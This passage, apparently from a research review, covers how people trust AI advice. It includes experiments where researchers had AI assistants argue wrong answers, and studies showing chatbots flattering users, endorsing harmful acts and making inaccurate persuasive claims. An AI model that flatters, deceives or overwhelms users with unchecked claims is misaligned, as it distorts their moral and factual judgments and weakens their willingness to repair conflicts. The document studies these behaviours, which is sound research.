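|---|---|---|
| Stay home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself | Reason only | 40% |
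| Go to the party, because being there shows that you care | Recommendation and reason | 31% |
| Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation | Recommendation only | 29% |

Participants more often chose the advisor that shared their values but not their supposed verdict than the one that shared only the verdict. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an advisor to show them an alternative in terms they care about. If so, people want more than confirmation, and they might still listen to an advisor that disagrees with them.

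But a general preference for shared values doesn't fit the table well. The advisor that matched in both respects also shared the person's values, yet it did no better than the one that matched only in its recommendation. Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to measure values and never asked participants what they would do, so a simpler explanation is possible. People may have just picked an advisor who recommended what they already wanted to do. If the questionnaire predicted this correctly 60% of the time, that 60% of people would have two suitable advisors to choose from, and the other 40% would have only one. The advisors would then get about 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices, which is almost exactly the pattern in the table.

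The preference also weakened when participants imagined giving the advisors new tasks, such as responding to an apology, dividing a charity donation or screening job candidates. Among those willing to use an advisor, choices shifted towards the one that matched in both respects, and no advisor was clearly the most popular. Participants could no longer see what each advisor would say about these tasks, so they had to rely on their impressions from the earlier dilemmas.

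Many people preferred no advisor at all. As mentioned earlier, refusals rose from 12% for consulting an advisor to 38% for letting it act. Differences between tasks can't explain this rise, because both figures come from the same six tasks. When an advisor would only draft a message that they could edit, people refused in 27% of choices. When it would act alone, they were about as likely to refuse for personal matters (37%) as for decisions affecting others (40%).

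This caution makes sense, since a person who only consults an advisor can still reject what it says. But that protects them only to the extent that they notice bad advice, and most participants who read ChatGPT's contradictory answers believed the advice had made no difference to them. In Park and colleagues' study, the third of participants with the clearest priorities among their values refused to consult any advisor in 17% of choices, compared with 5% for the third with the least clear priorities. If the same is true outside the laboratory, the people who consult AI most readily about moral questions may be those with the least settled views to test its advice against.

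## Experiments in which the right answer is known

When researchers give people contradictory moral advice, they know that some of it must be bad, but usually not which piece. If the questions have known answers, researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice and compare that with how often the advisor is wrong. But such questions are less purely moral. Some have nothing to do with morality, such as whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard. Others put a factual question inside a moral decision, such as whether a building holds enemy fighters or whether a defendant will return for trial.

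### Five conversations with an AI assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports the most direct test, a set of four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an AI model, and answered those again.

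The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, which showed how much its earlier accuracy affected its influence. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table gives the share who switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

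| Advisor, and the participant's view of the fifth question | Saw correct answers? | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI; participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| AI; participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| AI; participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| AI; participant confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
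| AI; participant confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Human; participant confident, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The next two come from a single experiment with 420 students, and cover only the 203 who had conversations. The others received a simpler kind of advice, described below. Participants who saw the correct answers relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong, while those who didn't see them made no such adjustment. Jones and colleagues decided at random who would see the answers, so differences between groups of students can't easily explain the result.

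Among confident participants who saw no answers, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 48% and the helpful one 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage for the helpful assistant, perhaps ten points, but large enough to rule out one close to the 46 points found when people saw the answers.

### Which participants made a mistake

In that experiment, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation. The 67% figure therefore means that two-thirds of these participants gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of, although their greater reliance on an assistant with a better record looks like good calibration.

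They may still have been reasonable to switch. People in these experiments were badly overconfident, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who knew this would give such an answer a 55% chance of being right. If an assistant has been right four times out of four, a simple estimate of its chance of being right next time is 5/6, which comes from adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record. When the two disagree, the odds that the participant is right are then (55 × 1) to (45 × 5), or about a 20% chance. If the assistant has instead been wrong all four times, the same calculation gives the participant an 86% chance.

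The 21% and the 61% who followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times therefore made the clearer mistake. The 61% were answering the question they felt least sure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Participants who never saw the correct answers are harder to criticise. They had little evidence about the assistant's record, and many probably knew that chatbots tend to do well on physics and logic questions. It was reasonable for them to follow the assistant, even though the researchers had arranged for this to lead to wrong answers. Their results show how easily an assistant's errors can go unnoticed, which is a different problem from people ignoring errors they have seen.

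The errors were also harder to notice because the researchers had chosen difficult questions. The 90 students who tried them beforehand got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Only 19% got the canoe question right (the water level falls). People who know so little about a subject can't easily test an argument about it. An assistant that was always wrong about easier questions would probably have lost its influence sooner.

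Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability started out more accurate, but they were no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Noticing errors and acting on them

Unsure participants who had not seen the answers thought the always-wrong assistant had said incorrect things more often than the helpful one, rating the frequency at 4.0 and 3.0 respectively on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet the two assistants were equally persuasive. Participants who did see the answers rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still took its advice.

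*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways feedback can fail. It may leave a person's belief about the AI unchanged, change it too little, or change it without changing how much the person relies on the AI. The third fits the participants who rated the assistant low but followed it anyway. It also resembles the case of the absurd moral advisor described earlier, whose users rated it poorly but remained open to its influence.

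Participants were also poor at telling why an assistant was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, even though the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. Someone who mistakes deception for an honest error may check only the facts, when there is reason to doubt the whole argument.

Earlier research also suggests that people can learn from feedback. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people sorted items from a production line with a machine's help and then learned whether each item was faulty. In such studies, people generally trust a machine more when it is more accurate.

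However, no two assistants are easier to tell apart than one that is always right and one that is always wrong. If a user wants to know whether a chatbot is right 90% or 70% of the time, each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 9/7, and each wrong answer divides them by 3. After ten answers, nine of them right, the evidence favours 90% by only about 3 to 1. After 30 answers, 27 of them right, the ratio is about 33 to 1. A user would need dozens of answers, each clearly right or wrong, to detect a difference that matters a good deal.

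### Human advisors and one-line hints

In the fourth experiment, 263 US adults talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant whom the researchers had assigned an answer to defend. All of them saw the correct answers afterwards. Across all five conversations, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. Those figures include conversations in which the two sides agreed from the start. When the two sides disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human advisors persuaded 50%.

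Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI, but it could equally reflect a difference in skill between the AI and human advisors. The researchers called both "an advisor". Participants who talked to the AI usually guessed that it was an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI. That belief made no detectable difference to how often the human persuaded them. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. Even when defending the right answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The result therefore doesn't contradict the surveys in which people say they trust human advisors more.

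A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisors. One possible reason is that a human advisor who had been right might still explain the answer badly. The AI also had a great deal of influence before it had any record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these systems mostly starts high and falls when they see mistakes, but one of their comparisons suggests that it can also rise. In conversations where the AI's answer didn't depend on its record, its success rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90% in the fifth, after four right answers.

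To find out how much the conversation itself mattered, the researchers gave the other 217 of the 420 students one-line hints from "the LLM Assistant" instead of conversations. Each hint named the supposedly correct answer. In the final round, hints persuaded 17% of people and conversations 42%. But the source's record had a similar effect with hints as with conversations. Among people who saw the correct answers, hints from a source that had always been right persuaded 25%, and hints from one that had always been wrong persuaded 6%. Among those who didn't, the figures were 19% and 16%. People seem to learn whether a source is reliable, and a conversation also makes it more persuasive.

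Conversations influenced people more than hints did, but in the moral experiments described earlier, adding reasons to a recommendation made little or no difference. This may be partly because a conversation differs from a hint in several ways, including giving people a chance to object. A physics argument can also tell people something they didn't know, whereas most people can already think of the usual reasons for keeping or breaking a promise.

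### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

True answers were only somewhat easier for the AI to defend than false ones. In conversations where the AI's record couldn't have influenced whether its answer was true, it succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. If the difference were much larger, people could protect themselves from a bad advisor without any feedback.

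Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were confident. In the researchers' model, the advantage is about 1 percentage point for someone who is 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for someone who is 90% confident. People who were right were much harder to mislead when they were confident, but confidence made less difference to people who were wrong. With one-line hints, the truth had no advantage.

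Some of the advantage came from the AI conceding, which it did in 8% of conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood and in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended the truth. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The AI had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9, and it conceded more than half the time. Few moral questions involve an error this easy to expose.

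Among confident participants who saw no correct answers, the assistant succeeded in 81% of its early attempts to argue for the truth and 48% of those to argue for a falsehood. Although people resisted some of the falsehoods, by the fifth conversation those who had been hearing them were no more suspicious of the assistant than anyone else.

### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants a factual question as part of a decision with much higher stakes. Participants imagined controlling an armed drone. They saw eight aerial photographs, each for less than a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer,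 and they then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot said it could make mistakes, but participants didn't know that its advice was random. It disagreed with them in 6 of the 12 rounds, regardless of whether they were right. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and participants reported taking the task seriously.

In the first experiment, 135 students were right 72.1% of the time before hearing from the robot. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. Their decisions about whether to fire differed from their first answer in 61.9% of these cases. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds. UC Merced's summary, *Study* (2024), reports a fall from about 70% to about 50%, but that applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. Across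 all 12 rounds, accuracy in the first experiment would have fallen from 72% to about 63%.

If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to 46.3%. Of 1,000 disagreements, about 721 would begin with a right answer and 279 with a wrong one. Reversing 58.3% of each would keep about 300 right answers and correct about 163 wrong ones. Actual accuracy was 7.5 points higher because people were more willing to reverse wrong answers. Reversing about 53% of right answers and 72% of wrong ones would produce the reported figures.

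Participants had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong. Those who changed their answer had been 49% confident in their original answer on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. This helped somewhat, but the advice contained no information, so they would have done best to ignore it.

The second experiment had 423 online participants. When the robot disagreed, people reversed 67.3% of their answers, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have been 44.8%. The lower reported figure suggests that people reversed right answers more often than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the size of this fall is less certain than in the first experiment.

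Participants had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing, because nobody told them whether any answer was right. Frequent disagreement could have been a clue, but if the robot's mistakes were independent of theirs, even a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree at least six times in 12 rounds with about one in six participants as accurate as the students. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Deferring to the robot would have made sense if those ratings had been accurate.

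A human-like appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, it didn't matter whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the second, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a human-like robot disagreed, 68.9% when a box-like machine with the same voice and responses disagreed, and 65.1% when the machine gave its verdicts only as text. A responsive voice may have added a few percentage points, but a human-like body seems to have added nothing more.

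In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". This is the most clearly moral result, since it suggests that people wanted more persuasion before killing someone than before sparing them. But this reluctance only reduced the robot's influence, and the task still tested people's memory.

### Pretrial release and lending

Two early studies, from before chatbots were common, used real outcomes. When courts in the United States decide whether to release a defendant before trial, many consult a statistical estimate of the risk that the person will be rearrested or fail to return to court. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 lay people each estimate this risk for 25 real defendants. Only some participants saw an algorithm's estimate. The researchers scored each answer as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimated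 probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the defendant was rearrested or failed to return and 0 otherwise.

People scored 0.756 alone and 0.786 with the algorithm's help, while the algorithm scored 0.807 by itself. Their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy had no detectable relationship to how well it did on the cases they saw. People who were more confident in their own estimates did worse. Participants could tell roughly how much the algorithm had influenced them, unlike most people who read ChatGPT's contradictory moral advice.

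The participants never learned what the defendants did, so it isn't surprising that they misjudged the algorithm. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested whether that information would help. They had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 judge the risk that borrowers would default on loans. Each person judged 40 cases, and the researchers tried several ways of presenting the algorithm's estimate. One group learned the real outcome after every case.

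Adding feedback to the algorithm's estimate made people less accurate. In the pretrial task, those who received feedback scored 0.751, compared with 0.774 for those who saw only the estimate and 0.750 for those who worked alone. In the lending task, feedback lowered the score from 0.802 to 0.779. Feedback also did not help people judge the algorithm's accuracy or rely on it more when its estimates were better. Of the ten combinations of task and presentation, only one led people to rely more on better estimates, and three led them to rely less on better estimates.

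In Green and Chen's experiment, people matched the algorithm's estimate much less often after learning the first outcome, and they made many more estimates of 0% or 100%. They appear to have treated each outcome as showing what the right estimate had been. Suppose a defendant has a 30% risk of violating the terms of release. An estimate of 30% earns 0.79 on average, and an estimate of 0% earns 0.70. But there is a 70% chance that the defendant commits no violation, in which case 0% looks like the better estimate.

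In the conversation experiments, by contrast, participants could tell from each correct answer whether the assistant had been right. Feedback seems to help people learn whom to trust when it clearly shows whether the advice was right, but it can mislead them when it shows only one outcome of a risky decision.

The test of calibration was also demanding, because everyone in a given task used the same algorithm and its accuracy differed between participants according to the cases they happened to see. Participants could hardly know in advance which defendants would make a reasonable estimate look inaccurate. They were lay people, and professional judges may behave differently.

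People's reliance on the algorithm varied with the defendant's race rather than with the quality of the estimates. In the first study, when the algorithm's estimate was higher than the average estimate of people working alone, it had about a quarter more influence on people's estimates for Black defendants than for white ones. The same pattern appeared in the second study.

### How far this applies to moral advice

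Someone who asks a chatbot about breaking a promise to a friend is most like the participants who never saw the correct answers. The friend's reaction gives some feedback, but forgiveness doesn't prove that breaking the promise was right, just as one repaid loan doesn't prove that the lender was wrong to see a risk. Feedback can also be one-sided. Green and Chen could only use defendants whom courts had released, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A housing official may similarly hear much more about the families who received flats than about those who didn't.

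It is reasonable to infer that a chatbot could give poor moral advice for a long time without losing much influence. The moral experiment with the absurd advisor also suggests this, but most of the inference is extrapolation. Jones and colleagues asked no moral questions, used five short conversations in a single sitting, and didn't pay participants for accuracy. They say it isn't clear that their results would hold in ethics or politics, where people often have strong views tied to their identity.

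People with strong views might be harder to mislead, since confident participants were harder to persuade, but people tend to ask for advice when they are unsure. People may also be more suspicious of AI on moral questions than on physics. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot advisor had any moral authority.

The percentages from the puzzle experiments are unlikely to carry over to moral advice. An assistant that was always wrong persuaded 89% of unsure people when they weren't shown the answers to the puzzles, while reversing an algorithm's advice about favouring a friend changed only 11% to 21% of choices. The finding about feedback is more likely to apply, because it depends on whether people can discover an advisor's mistakes, which is usually harder with moral advice than with puzzles.

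Researchers could test this more directly with moral cases on which almost everyone agrees. An AI could give bad advice on some of them, and the researchers could then tell half the participants how most people had answered. That would show whether people can learn from feedback to distrust a bad moral advisor, although the feedback would still be other people's opinions.

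## How flattery, fluency and a human manner raise trust

People who can't check a chatbot's moral advice have to judge it by what they can notice, such as whether it takes their side, how well it argues, how sure it sounds and how friendly it is. Any of these could raise trust without making the advice more reliable. The best-studied of them is taking the user's side.

### Taking the user's side

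Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to affirm or flatter a user more than the case warrants. Early research, as summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), looked mainly at whether models repeat a user's opinions or factual mistakes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy more broadly, by how often a model endorses what the user did. A model can endorse a user's actions while disagreeing with their words. If someone says "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what is right for you" contradicts them but still tells them what they hope to hear.

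Between March and August 2025, the researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They used three sets of material:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply from Reddit or a professional columnist.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all with a top comment saying that they were.
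- More than 6,000 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as faking a former supervisor's signature.

For the first and third sets, GPT-4o grouped the replies by whether they explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly declined to endorse it, endorsed it only by implication, or were neutral. Human annotators confirmed that it could reliably tell the first two groups apart, but not the last two. The endorsement rate is therefore the share of explicit endorsements among replies in the first two groups.

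Human advisors endorsed the user's action in 39% of the advice requests, while the models endorsed it in about 86% on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the possibly harmful acts. On the forum posts, where they had to choose one of two labels, they cleared 51% of the people the forum had blamed.

The journal version, published in *Science* in 2026, summarises these results as AI affirming users "49% more often than humans", which appears to mean percentage points. On the advice requests, a relative increase of 49% would be a rise from 39% to 58%, but the models reached about 87% by the journal's slightly revised figures.

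But most replies to advice requests took no explicit position, so the typical model's rate was calculated from only 885 of its 3,027 replies. If 87% of those were endorsements, the model explicitly endorsed about a quarter of all users and explicitly declined to endorse about 4%. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other replies in different ways, so excluding those replies doesn't explain the gap between models and humans.

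### A forum's verdict as the standard

The 51% figure shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but it isn't enough to show that they were biased towards the user. The forum had blamed the poster in all 2,000 posts, so a model could only disagree in the poster's favour, and one that answered at random would have sided with the poster about half the time.

A better test of flattery compares a model's verdict on a post with what it tells the poster, because this doesn't assume that the forum was right. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models first judged posts of this kind independently and then replied to the posters. Their verdicts moved in the poster's favour significantly more often than against. For two of the models, only 4.0% and 3.5% of verdicts that had cleared the poster changed to blame.

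Researchers can also present the same conflict to a model from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) counts it as sycophancy when the model tells each party that they did nothing wrong. Those answers are inconsistent if one party must be to blame, but in some conflicts neither is, as may be true of the broken promise to help a friend move house.

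The forum's verdict is also a rough standard because Cheng and colleagues took it from the top comment, which can win the most votes even when many readers disagree. But The Decoder describes one case that seems clear. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and the top comment explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the person wasn't at fault and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

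In a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng objected that popular comments may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where humans flatter too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an advisor, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users expect neutrality, and paid online raters gave similar results. Strangers are a sensible comparison for someone who wants to know whether they wronged a friend.

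### Feeling right and trusting the flatterer

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in the US. In the first, 804 people imagined being the poster in one of four forum conflicts. They read either a GPT-4o reply saying they were not at fault or a rewritten version that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

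The table shows the difference in ratings between people who received the flattering version and people who received the critical one. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
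| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's performance | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust (its honesty and integrity) | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Going by these figures, people in the imagined conflicts rated how right they were at about 3.3 after the critical reply and 5.3 after the flattering one. The effects were smaller when the conflict was real. Even people who had talked to the flattering version were, on average, slightly above the midpoint in their willingness to make amends.

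The differences in trust were smaller than the differences in how right people felt. But in the first experiment, people trusted the flattering model more, even though its replies were mistaken by the forum's standard. They didn't know the forum's verdict, so they couldn't have checked the replies against it. They seem to have treated agreement as a sign of quality.

Neither experiment had a neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap in trust could therefore come from criticism lowering trust as much as from flattery raising it. In the second experiment, the critical chatbot's replies depended no more on the facts than the flattering one's did, and it would have condemned someone who had behaved well. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance changes how right people feel, but not which participants ended up mistaken.

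The journal version adds a third experiment, with 801 people. Flattery again made participants feel more in the right (by 43%) and less willing to repair the conflict (by 21%). The journal version also reports that participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their messages to the other person in the conflict after a critical reply from the AI, and in 50% after a flattering one.

Flattery had a larger effect on people who thought the advisor was objective. In the preprint, people were about equally likely to describe the flattering and critical chatbots as objective or fair, so many apparently didn't notice that the flattering one was simply taking their side. People who do notice flattery may still trust the advisor. In Cheung's donation experiment, people rated chatbots as more sycophantic than human advisors and still trusted them more.

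### How training can reward flattery

Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences. People compare two replies and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that this model scores highly. This process can make a chatbot flatter users heavily even when people only slightly prefer flattering replies.

When a chatbot is trained on people's choices between replies, a small bias towards flattery can have a large effect. If people choose a flattering reply over an equally useful candid one 60% of the time, the usual mathematical model converts those 60:40 odds into a difference in reward of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Full training then multiplies the chatbot's odds of flattering by *e*^(0.41/*β*), where *β* measures how strongly training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If *β* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰,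 or about 58, so a chatbot that flattered people half the time would now do it 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this end point exactly, and developers can reward other qualities as well.

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies also have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users like it and keep coming back. But they note that users complained publicly when an update made GPT-4o "overly sycophantic". Companies can therefore lose users' goodwill when the flattery is noticeable.

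Most sycophancy may arise before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in small open models. One of them, SmolLM3 3B, validated the user in 18.9% of replies to advice requests before it was trained to imitate example conversations, and in 80.9% afterwards. Preference training then lowered the figure to 75.6%, but made the model somewhat more likely to accept the user's description of the problem (94.7%, up from 91.3%).

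This suggests that a company could change how it collects ratings and still end up with a flattering chatbot. Human preferences may still be a cause, because people or earlier models wrote the example conversations, and flattery may have shaped those too.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Newer models still flatter people. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them in September 2026 on 390 conversations in which the right response was to resist the user's view. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more of the conversations.

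Another 110 conversations tested whether the models gave support when the user deserved it. Seven of the eight models each failed in at most 5.5% of these, but Grok 4.6 failed in 26.4%, so part of its low sycophancy may come from being less supportive in general. Instructing the models to be factual reduced flattery but made all eight worse at giving deserved support. Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate rose from 1.8% to 12.8%, and Gemini's from 5.5% to 41.8%. A model can become less flattering without getting better at judging when the user is right.

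The users in these conversations were simulated. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, criticises this area of research more generally for not studying what people perceive as sycophantic.

It is unclear whether AI sycophancy is getting worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, some as recent as September 2026. All of them gave more points in favour of what the user was already inclined to do than against it, but newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. In contrast, Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* reports that a Stanford group found sycophancy had grown while many other known weaknesses of language models had faded.

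The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models almost never failed older tests, such as those for echoing an opinion or backing down when challenged, but they still showed social sycophancy on a sample of ten prompts. If the feedback loop were strong and unopposed, sycophancy should have risen on most tests by now.

### Fluent arguments and false claims

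A chatbot can also persuade people by arguing well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could change the political opinions of 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The researchers used an AI model to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

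Asking the models to provide facts and evidence worked better than seven other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for only asking them to be as persuasive as possible. In general, models that made more factual claims were more persuasive.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the facts-and-evidence strategy made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this strategy, of which 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78% accuracy with other strategies. The table shows how other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

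| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply that a trained model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent facts instead of finding real ones | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

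The last row suggests that false claims were not what persuaded people. The models seem to have become more persuasive by making more claims, and less accurate as a side effect. But among open models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims, compared with about 0.9 in an average conversation. Nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes, so listeners may treat the amount of evidence as a sign of its quality.

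The experiments measured changes in opinion rather than trust, and the models had instructions to persuade, unlike ordinary chatbots. The results also may not apply to moral advice, since adding reasons made little or no detectable difference in the moral experiments described earlier, such as *Justification optional*. Presenting many facts is probably most persuasive on the factual parts of a moral question, such as how a patient would fare after a transplant.

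### Confidence and apparent intelligence

A confident tone helps a listener only if the advisor sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. The tests described earlier give little reason to expect this of language models on moral questions, because the models rarely showed indecision about who should get a kidney, even when people were divided.

Sounding confident may raise trust in an AI by making it seem intelligent. In nine studies with 3,895 people, *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* found that people infer an AI's morality at least partly from its intelligence, expecting an AI described as more intelligent to be more moral. That inference is shaky, because models' moral reasoning scores in *MOREBENCH* had almost no relationship to their scores in mathematics and coding. The nine studies are only indirect evidence about confident wording, since they varied how intelligent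 the AI was, not how sure it sounded.

### A human manner

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies in their first experiment. Half were neutral and machine-like, and half were warm and casual, like a close friend's. Tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

The effects of style on trust were small and differed between the two versions of the paper. The preprint reported that style affected both moral trust and people's willingness to use the model again. In the journal version, only one result held after correction for the number of tests, which was that flattery raised moral trust less when the style was friendly. The published estimates imply that flattery added about 0.6 points to moral trust in the machine-like style and almost nothing in the friendly one.

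One explanation is that people resent criticism less when it comes in a friendly tone, so the critical chatbot lost less of their trust. In that case, a human manner could help an honest advisor more than a flatterer. The confidence interval only just excludes zero, though, so this needs another experiment.

Believing that a human wrote the advice had a larger effect. In the third experiment, people rated identical replies 1.09 points higher on moral trust and 0.56 points higher on performance trust when the replies were labelled as coming from a person. But the label did not detectably change how much the replies influenced them. Holbrook and colleagues similarly found that giving a robot a human-like body hardly changed how often people deferred to it. A human source or manner seems to affect what people say about an advisor more than whether they follow its advice.

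### A tone that suits the situation

Warmth may also be more welcome in some situations than in others. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. In it, 447 people in China, mostly young and well educated, talked about stress for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm and used emojis or formal and efficient.

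Each participant then read a dilemma with or without a risk of death. The chatbot gave a scripted answer that either accepted harm to one person for the sake of others or refused to cause harm. Participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot was, how capable of moral choice it seemed, and how much moral emotion it appeared to have.

Warmth or formality alone had little effect on whether people saw moral agency or emotion in the chatbot. When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and caring. When lives were at risk, they saw more moral agency and emotion in the formal one, especially if it advised accepting harm to one person to save others. Zhang suggests that people took this advice as concern for saving lives rather than cold calculation.

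A human advisor's tone can be evidence of good judgment. A doctor who used emojis to discuss a fatal illness would seem not to have grasped how serious it was. But Zhang and Zhao set the chatbot's style before the dilemma appeared, so a good match between style and dilemma was due to chance and was not evidence of how well the chatbot understood the case.

Each of the eight combinations of style, stakes and advice had only about 56 people, so the more specific findings need replication. The experiment also measured impressions after one short conversation, not whether people would act on the advice.

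### When good advice has the same qualities

A good advisor also gives clear reasons, speaks kindly, sounds sure when the case is clear, and tells people they were right when they were. So if an experiment shows only that reasons or warmth raise trust, we can't tell from it whether the extra trust is a mistake.

To find out whether reasons help people judge advice or only persuade them to follow it, researchers would have to vary the quality of the advice and its presentation separately, using cases with clear answers. Suppose people follow 60% of good advice and 50% of bad advice when neither comes with reasons. If adding reasons raises both figures by 15 points, the reasons are only making the advice more persuasive. If people instead follow 75% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, the reasons are helping them tell the two apart.

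The puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that arguments can both help people recognize the truth and mislead them. Conversation gave the truth a modest advantage that one-line hints did not, but it also made falsehoods much more persuasive.

The research on flattery lacks a comparison with a chatbot that agrees with people when they are right and disagrees when they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues' chatbots took one side throughout, so participants could not choose such an advisor. If people came to trust it more than a flatterer over many conversations, their preference for agreement would be less worrying. If they still preferred the flatterer after learning which verdicts were wrong, that would show they were rewarding agreement at the expense of reliability.

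## Evidence from courts, child welfare and military training

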